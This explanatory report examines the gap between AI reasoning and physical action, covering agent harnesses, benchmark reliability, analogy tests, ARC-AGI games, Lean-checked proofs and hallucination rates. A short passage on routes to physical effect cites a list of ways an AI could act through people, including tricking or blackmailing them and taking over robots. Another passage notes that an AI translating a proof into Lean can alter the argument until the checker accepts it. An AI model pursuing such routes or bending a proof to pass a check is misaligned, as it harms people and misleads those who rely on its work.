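# AI Reasoning, Action in the Physical World, and What the Gap Between Them Means for Risk

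## What does it take to get from a correct judgement to a physical effect?

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, follow an argument and write code. Some of these models now reason at the level of specialists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. Progress on physical tasks has been slower. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a Claude model that programmed a robot dog many times faster than people had, but could not get the dog to bring back a beach ball.

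In this report, "the gap" means the difference between what AI systems can work out and what they can get done in the physical world. The gap affects how useful these systems are and how dangerous they could be, because most of the harm people fear from AI would have to reach the physical world.

### From text to action

A model on its own only produces text, and a harness turns that text into action. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* defines a harness as the software around a model that lets it use outside tools, remember earlier interactions and carry out multi-step tasks. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, such as opening a web page, and the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model or the harness stops it. A language model that pursues a goal in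 this way is an agent.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment acted on, and U the user or institution that authorizes the system to act. When the system succeeds or fails, the cause may lie in any of these parts. For example, a coding agent can do better with the same model if someone redesigns the commands it can use and the feedback it gets.

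Most of what researchers know about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which a particular combination of model and harness satisfied the rule. The rule can be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Benchmarks also tend to run in copies of websites or in simulators that reset after each attempt, so a mistaken refund loses no real money. A high score is good evidence that a system can do a kind of task, but much weaker evidence about what happens on a live account or a real machine.

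### Judging and acting

Suppose the water pump in the basement of a block of flats stops delivering water, though its motor still runs. The correct diagnosis is that the coupling, which joins the motor's shaft to the pump's, has sheared.

An agent could reach this by several kinds of judgement. It might draw an analogy, which means applying a relation from one situation to another that looks different. For example, when a bicycle's chain is off, the pedals turn but the wheel does not. It might have to decide whether a claim is true, such as the caretaker's claim that the motor has burnt out, which is false because the motor is running. It might also have to weigh an argument, such as a salesman's recommendation to buy a new pump because this one is twelve years old and old pumps fail. His premises are true, but they are a poor reason to replace a pump that needs one cheap part.

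To get water moving after the diagnosis, a person or machine has to perceive which of the two pumps in the basement is dead, plan the job so that the power is off before the guard comes off, and execute it with the right force on the right screw. The repairer then has to notice any failure. If the two shafts are slightly out of line, the pump will run today but wreck the new coupling within weeks. If the old coupling sheared because grit had jammed the pump, the new one will shear too, and the repairer has to recover by going back to the diagnosis.

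There is good evidence that AI systems can judge a situation correctly and still choose the wrong action, even when no physical object is involved. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) collected 19,663 moments from simulated households, text games, customer service, web browsing and similar settings. For each moment, they asked a model to choose the next action and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. GPT-6.1, the only model in the study that reasons at length before it answers, chose a correct action 88% of the time. In 85% of its errors, it answered every factual question about the moment correctly.

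That figure would be high in any case, because a model that gets nearly all the facts right has few misread moments in which to make errors. Misreading still matters, since GPT-6.1 chose wrongly about 30% of the time when it had a fact wrong and about 10% of the time when it had them all right. In a cleaner second experiment, Li and colleagues built situations in which the tested facts completely determine the right action. Some of the faster models could read every fact from the record, and could choose perfectly when given the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both at once. When ordinary code combined the models' own factual answers into an action, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%, so the models had the knowledge they needed but failed to combine it.

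Earlier work had found the same pattern and named it the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. Its written reasoning identified the right option 89% of the time, but the model did not reliably act on that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in simple grid worlds described in text, but cautions that such measurements alone do not show the cause of any single failure.

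More can go wrong with real equipment. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 tasks using a microscope that maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. GPT-4o succeeded on 88% of the tasks that required only use of the documentation and 33% of those that required only analysis of results. It failed in 29% of all trials, and about three quarters of those failures came from faulty code, the step between understanding the task and commanding the instrument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led earlier tests of materials-science questions, did worse than GPT-4o at the microscope. Both models date from 2024 and the numbers are out of date, but they still show a case where a ranking by knowledge did not predict the ranking by laboratory work.

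### Four routes to the pump

An agent's text could lead to a working pump in many ways. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, lists paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking people, doing whatever a remote worker or hacker can do, taking over robots, and using assistants with access to a biology laboratory. For most purposes, these reduce to four routes. An agent can get people to act, operate computers that run machines, direct a laboratory or factory, or move a robot.

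The obvious way for an AI to fix the pump is to hire a mechanic, who has all the skills needed to act and may even correct a wrong diagnosis. Agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website where, according to Zhu and Cai, an agent can search for workers, post a job, accept an applicant, inspect evidence that the work was done and release the payment. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site and described an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

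Checking the work is the weak point. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 job listings, all but one from RentAHuman, as they stood on 31 May 2026. Of these, 48.5% asked for action in the physical world and 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof. A photograph of a new coupling does not show whether the shafts are aligned. The audit also gives reason not to overstate the site's importance, since requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings and only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester.

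If the pump has a networked controller, the agent can act on it without anyone's help. It can confirm from the water pressure and motor current that the motor is spinning without a load, then switch it off. If there is a standby pump, the agent can start it and restore water to the flats, although the broken pump still needs repair. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way to connect agents to devices. Each device gets a driver, which is software that gives an agent simple commands for reading and setting values, along with a description of the device and its safety limits. QuEra, a maker of quantum computers, used the standard to let an agent develop a controller for part of a laser system. When a laser drifts off its required frequency, the controller restores it without human intervention 99.3% of the time.

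Laser tuning suits an agent well because it can find the fault and fix it through a computer. But no setting can repair a sheared coupling. An agent may also mistake a physical fault for a software one. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech were using Claude to run equipment that measures protein when foam in the samples caused errors, and they had to guide it to recognise that the problem was physical and not a software bug. An agent that sees the pump's pressure at zero could likewise spend the night restarting the controller.

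Laboratories and factories give AI another way to act physically, because they already have machines that turn a digital order into an object or an experiment. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has a laboratory where robots run experiments submitted as software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the robots tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. A separate program checked every design beforehand and blocked "paper experiments", which looked plausible but which the robots could not carry out. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the protocols, and the result covers a single protein.

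For the pump, the equivalent is to send a drawing of the coupling to an automated machine shop. If the agent has misjudged the width of the shaft from a photograph, the shop will follow the drawing exactly and the part won't fit. Even if the part is right, someone or something still has to install it on the shaft.

In August 2025 eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams to program robot dogs. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team on the tasks that both finished. Researchers call this kind of improvement from AI help uplift. Much of it came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team with Claude also failed to account for the room when it told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away,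 and an organiser had to grab the robot.

Less than a year later, Ilie and colleagues gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, with a researcher there to plug in the laptop and approve commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took under ten minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. When it tried to fetch the ball, however, the model got the dog behind it but pushed it with poor control. Nudging a rolling ball home requires quickly seeing that it has drifted, relating the drift to the last push and adjusting the next. People with a hand controller managed it after some practice. Neither 2025 team managed to write a program that did it, but a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded, so the hardware was not the obstacle. Loosening a rusted screw on a pump is the same kind of task and probably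 harder, although much depends on how the model controls the robot.

### Able, reliable, permitted

An agent that has repaired a pump once may fail the next time, or may not be allowed to try. It helps to distinguish capability (what a system can do in a test), reliability (what it does repeatedly under slightly different conditions) and deployment (what people allow and equip it to do in use).

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running every task five times. One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because both outcomes are perfectly predictable, but 0 if it succeeds half the time and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times in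 five. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, and overall reliability rose only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose a great deal. The models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Their confidence came to match their results better. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and neither involves physical equipment.

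How much unreliability is acceptable in an agent depends on who is supervising it. An agent that is right nine times in ten can usefully advise a mechanic but is unsafe to leave alone with the mains valve, especially since small risks of error add up over a job of many steps. How the agent fails also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that tests of systems that act on the outside world should cover recovery and examine the whole course of a task, not just its result. An agent that gives up before touching the pump and one that gives up with the pump in pieces and the water shut off have both failed to repair it, but the second has also left the tenants without water.

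The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent operates, even when its capabilities stay fixed. So far people have mostly limited that independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and found signs of human involvement in 73% of them; only 0.8% looked irreversible. When Claude stopped itself in Anthropic's own coding tool, it was asking for missing passwords or access 12% of the time and for approval another 11% of the time. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than users were giving them. The data come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude did the classifying, and about half of the actions were software engineering, where a person can usually undo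 a mistake.

A weak model can also have broad credentials while one that reasons well has no authority to act, as Zhu and Cai point out. If a building manager connects a mediocre agent to the pump controller and gives it a payment card, that agent can do more in the physical world than the best reasoner can from a chat window.

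## How well do language models reason by analogy?

Analogy tests are meant to isolate the ability to see what different situations have in common, such as a pump with a sheared coupling and a bicycle whose chain is off. The solver sees a pair of items, works out how they are related, and then has to find something that is related to a third item in the same way.

Many of these tests use strings of letters, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s because they require almost no knowledge of the world. An example is a b : a c :: j k : ?, which reads "a b is to a c as j k is to what?" From a b to a c, the first letter stays the same and the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Since j corresponds to a and k to b, j stays the same and k becomes l, so the answer is j l.

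Another possible answer is j c, which follows from the rule "change the last letter to c". That rule fits the example just as well, but people rarely choose it and most researchers mark it wrong. A score on these tests therefore depends partly on whether the solver prefers the rule that people prefer.

To check that a solver has grasped the relation and is not just familiar with the letters, researchers change the alphabet:

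| Alphabet | Example | New string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b → a c | j k | j l |
| Greek | α β → α γ | κ λ | κ μ |
| Symbols, in the order `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :` | `* @` → `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

With the symbols, the solver has to find the dollar sign in the list and read off the symbol after it, because nothing it has read before would supply the answer. The relation is the same in every row, so if a solver does well with Latin letters and badly with symbols, something other than the relation is making the problem harder. Researchers disagree about what that is.

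### The dispute over GPT-3

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve analogy problems without any training on them. They compared one version of the model, text-davinci-003, with 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the model beat the students' average on most types of letter-string problem. They also tried word analogies, short stories and digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell missing. If the rows run 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. People did better than GPT-3 on the stories, but GPT-3 matched or beat them on several other kinds of problem. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

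GPT-3's training data included many alphabets in order and probably many puzzles like these, so it may have solved them by drawing on familiar examples. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the problems so that they kept the same relations but were unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. A solver that relies on the relations should do about as well on the altered problems.

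For the letter strings, they shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or used a list of symbols instead, and showed the solver the new order each time. They gave the problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with an unfamiliar alphabet as with the ordinary one, but the models' scores fell sharply, especially with symbols.

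But people's average fell to 36% on problems with one complication, such as a new string that ran backwards or used numbers in place of letters, compared with 27% for GPT-4. With three complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%. People's clearest advantage was their steady performance on easy problems.

GPT-4 solved 81% of the ordinary digit matrices and people solved 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly stated where the blank was all nine times, so it had not misread the format. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or people, but Lewis and Mitchell had left out the problems that depend on numerical order, so a solver only had to see which symbols were the same and which were different.

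The stories came from an older set of 18 problems. In one, a mule finds some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to get some to check, but is disappointed because he cannot reach them. In the matching story, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but is disappointed because she cannot afford them. In the decoy, the same girl wants the records, finds they cost too much, and decides they are probably boring. The two stories about the girl have the same characters and objects but differ in what causes what.

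In Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 chose the right story 16 times out of 18 when it came first and 11 times out of 18 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell ran the problems again and found that order strongly affected GPT-4's answers but not people's. They also noticed that the right story often matched the original almost sentence by sentence, which would let a solver choose it without thinking about causes. When they rewrote the right stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's performance seemed to drop more than people's did.

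### Children, adults and four models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared four newer models, released in 2024, with 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults. They ran each model about 55 times on slightly shifted versions of the problems. Each alphabet had five problems. The Greek alphabet tested near transfer, meaning transfer to something fairly similar, and the list of symbols tested far transfer. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved.

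| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored almost as well as the adults with the Latin alphabet but worse than the children with symbols. The children had no more trouble with symbols than with letters. Their errors were mostly on the harder rules, such as c d : b d :: m m n n : ?, where the answer is l l n n. Across the three alphabets, they solved that type of problem 38% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

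Some of the models' errors came from choosing a different rule. People never gave literal answers (j c in the example above), but these made up 5% to 21% of each model's answers. If they counted as correct, GPT-4o's overall score would rise from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%. But literal answers don't explain the whole drop with unfamiliar alphabets, because Claude 3.5 lost 22 percentage points between letters and symbols and only 5% of its answers were literal.

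The test conditions also differed in important ways. The models got a worked example that the people did not, and they could see their answers to earlier problems. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for an answer but leaves almost no room to work through the problem. A child can work through it by pointing to a symbol in the on-screen list and counting along.

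### Analogies between words

Models do much better when the analogy depends on the meanings of words. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models 846 problems of the form A : B :: C : ?, which people had answered in an earlier study. They then asked 390 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well the answers preserved the relation. On average, five of the six models scored higher than people, led by GPT-5-mini. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters gave "chaos", the best human answer, 5.62 and "shock", which models offered, 6.38.

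GPT-5-mini's average lead over people was only 0.18 points, and it came from people giving many poor answers that few others shared. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers from people and models, the models' lead disappeared. So the models were more consistent than people, but their typical answer was no better.

The study also tested an old theory that the four words in a good analogy form a parallelogram when words are plotted as points, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. The arrow from "king" to "queen", moved to start at "man", should end near "woman". In symbols, if A is to B as C is to D, then D = C + (B − A). Models' answers fitted this pattern better than people's did, and raters preferred answers that fitted it. Liu and colleagues measured the fit with a separate map of word positions calculated from text, so the result does not show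 that the models compute their answers this way.

Musker and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B alongside people on another set of analogies. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Claude 3 reached human level on the task that depended on the content of the words, while the other two models fell short. It cautions that these results come from a single experimental setup.

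Lewis and Mitchell left word analogies out of their tests because models probably solve them easily from what they learn about how words occur together. Success on word analogies is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply a relation to unfamiliar material. The ability to solve them is still useful, because most requests to language models involve words with familiar meanings.

### Shortcuts or missing skills?

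According to the shortcut explanation, models solve analogies by relying on similarities to problems in their training data, and fail when a change removes those similarities. This accounts for why their scores fall with shuffled alphabets and symbols, and why they succeed with words.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that the altered alphabets test counting rather than analogical reasoning. To find the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate a letter in a list and count along from it. Language models were bad at counting, so a model could understand the relation and still give the wrong letter. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) recounts that when Webb and his co-authors let models write and run code for operations such as counting, the models' scores on shuffled alphabets improved.

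The objection is right about some models. Stevenson and colleagues asked their four models which letter or symbol came before or after a given one. Llama 3.1 could do this with Latin and Greek letters but not with symbols, and its analogy scores fell sharply on symbols too. Claude 3.5, however, answered well in all three alphabets but still got steadily worse at the analogies across them. GPT-4o could find neighbouring letters in Greek, yet it solved far fewer analogies in Greek than in Latin. These two models had the supposedly missing skill, at least when they had to do nothing else.

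This looks like what Li and colleagues found in agents, a failure to combine knowledge. An analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet also requires several steps at once: finding the rule, matching up the strings, looking up a position and writing the answer. With ten tokens of output, a model must do nearly all of this before it writes anything.

Studies of the models' internal workings suggest that they have trouble stepping backwards through the alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traces the parts of small models that handle abstract rules, and includes letter strings as a check. After two worked examples, the models had largely mastered problems where the last letter moves forward, such as a b c → a b d. They did worse when the first letter had to move back, as in b c d → a c d. On these problems, a Gemma model copied the unchanged last letter correctly every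 time but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time.

Stevenson and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a stable internal representation of "antonym" in language models but not of "previous" or "next". If so, this helps explain why the same model can be excellent at word analogies and poor at letter strings. The finding supports Webb and colleagues' view that models lacked a specific skill. However, one could reasonably argue that "next" is itself an abstract relation, and that failing to apply it to a new list is a failure of analogy.

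Stevenson and colleagues object that solving the problem with code is very different from what a child does. That difference matters for whether models think like people, but it matters less for what an agent can get done, because an agent can normally run code and is free to use it to count.

The counting objection also doesn't explain two of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Moving the blank in a digit matrix or swapping the order of two stories adds no counting and no unfamiliar symbols. GPT-4 had a real weakness in both cases, and shortcuts are a good explanation for it.

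### Which failures remain

All these failures occurred in models that answered more or less immediately. Newer models usually reason at length first, which gives them room to find a letter's position and then use it. Long and colleagues gave five of these newer models 1,200 problems each on a scrambled alphabet. The strings used neighbouring letters in the easier half of the problems and letters two places apart in the harder half.

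| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Two places apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

The best models have overcome this failure. Four of the five models scored above 51.5%, the average for people on the harder kind of problem in Webb and colleagues' 2025 study. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which scored 89% on the easier problems at low effort and 99% at high effort. But longer reasoning did not always produce better answers. GLM-5.3 took the most time per problem and was the least accurate.

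The weaker models often failed at problems that required replacing one out-of-place letter in a string. For example, in an alphabet that begins m q a t z, m q z t should become m q a t. Kimi K3 solved 48% of the harder problems of this type, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8 solved 3%. A model can therefore have a respectable average score and still fail almost all the harder problems of one type.

Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet from a benchmark that Webb and his co-authors had already published. Some of the models may have seen similar problems in training, so the scores are weaker evidence of transfer than they would have been in 2023. The study did not cover lists of symbols, matrices with a moved blank or stories in a different order. The failures on those tasks were in GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. GPT-5.4 could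 probably handle a list of symbols, which requires the same steps as a scrambled alphabet. It is harder to guess whether the order of two stories still affects a model's choice, but anyone using a model to compare cases can check by asking again with the order reversed.

### Puzzles and games that no model has seen

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests address the problem of familiarity by using new puzzles and keeping some private. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. This is an analogy problem in which the solver has to discover both the relevant parts and how they are related.

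The best models have nearly solved it. *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Smaller systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's annual contest, where entries have to run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. A tiny model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, reached 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. Some of these puzzles evidently do not require the broad knowledge of a large language model.

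ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, adds action by putting an agent into a simple turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent has to try things, work out what they do and plan accordingly. At first, models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model had scored a record 30.2%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

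Part of that rise came from the harness. A few days after the July record, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness was limiting its models' performance. The company changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

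ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, lets a model use the memory features that its developer built for it. The choice makes a very large difference:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard (%) | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |
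| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Scores with the provider adapter are a better guide to what an agent could do in practice than scores under the standard harness, because nobody would deploy an agent with its memory switched off. The standard scores show how much the result depends on that memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% under the standard harness at maximum effort.

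The same analysis compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need much more trial and error than people even when they won. The model wrote its own shorthand for the objects in a game, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. It took the abstract structure from an unfamiliar scene and used it to act, which is much closer to what the pump requires than filling in a letter. A full run with the adapter cost between $17,000 and $24,000, whereas the human players received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

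Models that do well on the grid puzzles can still do badly on the games. On the leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 (the puzzles) and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 (the games). Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.6%. These models can usually find a relation when they are given the examples, but they rarely succeed when they have to produce the examples themselves by acting.

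A good harness may make up for some of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open Qwen model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out. It scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The contest uses its own set of games, so this score is not directly comparable with those above, but it shows that playing well no longer requires the largest models.

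These results are evidence against the view that models only match new problems to old ones. Models cannot have memorised solutions to private games, but developers can train them on public games in the same style. ARC Prize says that the result does not prove human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also pause until the player moves, whereas a ball keeps rolling while a robot decides what to do. Researchers need to test robots directly to find out whether they can transfer a skill to unfamiliar objects.

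Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, yet the same model quickly programmed the robot dog in Project Fetch. A model can learn that kind of programming from plenty of published code, but Opus 4.7 had nothing similar to draw on for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

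## How well do language models judge truth and weigh arguments?

The ARC-AGI-3 games have definite goals, so it is clear whether a player has won. Claims and arguments are often harder to settle. A computer can check a formal proof in hours, and a person can look up most facts. A forecast can't be checked until the events happen, and people never agree on some arguments about politics or personal conduct. If models learn from having their answers checked, they should reason best where answers are easy to check, and results from 2026 partly support this.

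### Formal proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It places all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, on a single line, which tightly limits how unevenly the primes can be spread among the whole numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics.

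*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Ordinary papers leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to contain all of them. For example, a proof that applies the theorem "every prime greater than 2 is odd" to 7 must include proofs that 7 is prime and that 7 is greater than 2. A small program called the kernel checks that each has exactly the form the theorem requires, and rejects the proof if either is missing or slightly different. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof, and that nobody has to read 17 million lines to know whether the reasoning in them is valid.

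The kernel's approval is not enough on its own. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any such proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

- Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted the wording.
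- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The first question still depends on human judgement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous. A formal proof can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October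 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did.

A Lean check also doesn't establish that a written proof accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its prose version. When an AI translates a proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The formal theorem may still hold, but readers who want to rely on the prose proof have to check it separately.

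Checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. An unrelated bug in an older version of a second checker had let the proof through there too. Lean's developers fixed the kernel and added more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under close human supervision. The guarantee still depends on the consistency of set theory and on the software that runs the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), con-leche's main developer, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent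 try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

The Riemann proof has passed these newer checkers too. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of only 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

Human understanding is further behind. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument, and that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft, still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. By contrast, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, was written for people to read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's proof within hours.

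### Factual recall

A model that can prove a famous theorem may still invent a date or a legal citation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, and they may decline to answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

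hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 20 | 180 | 100 | 180 ÷ 300 = 60% |
| Model B | 400 | 20 | 60 | 520 | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% |

Model A gave a wrong answer to 18% of the questions, compared with 6% for Model B, so its rate of 60% is not the share of its answers that were wrong. Model A can answer many more questions correctly, but it usually guesses when it can't.

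Leading models differ just as widely. The figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from two announcements by Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The other two are on the benchmark's page.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate (%) |
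|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4 |

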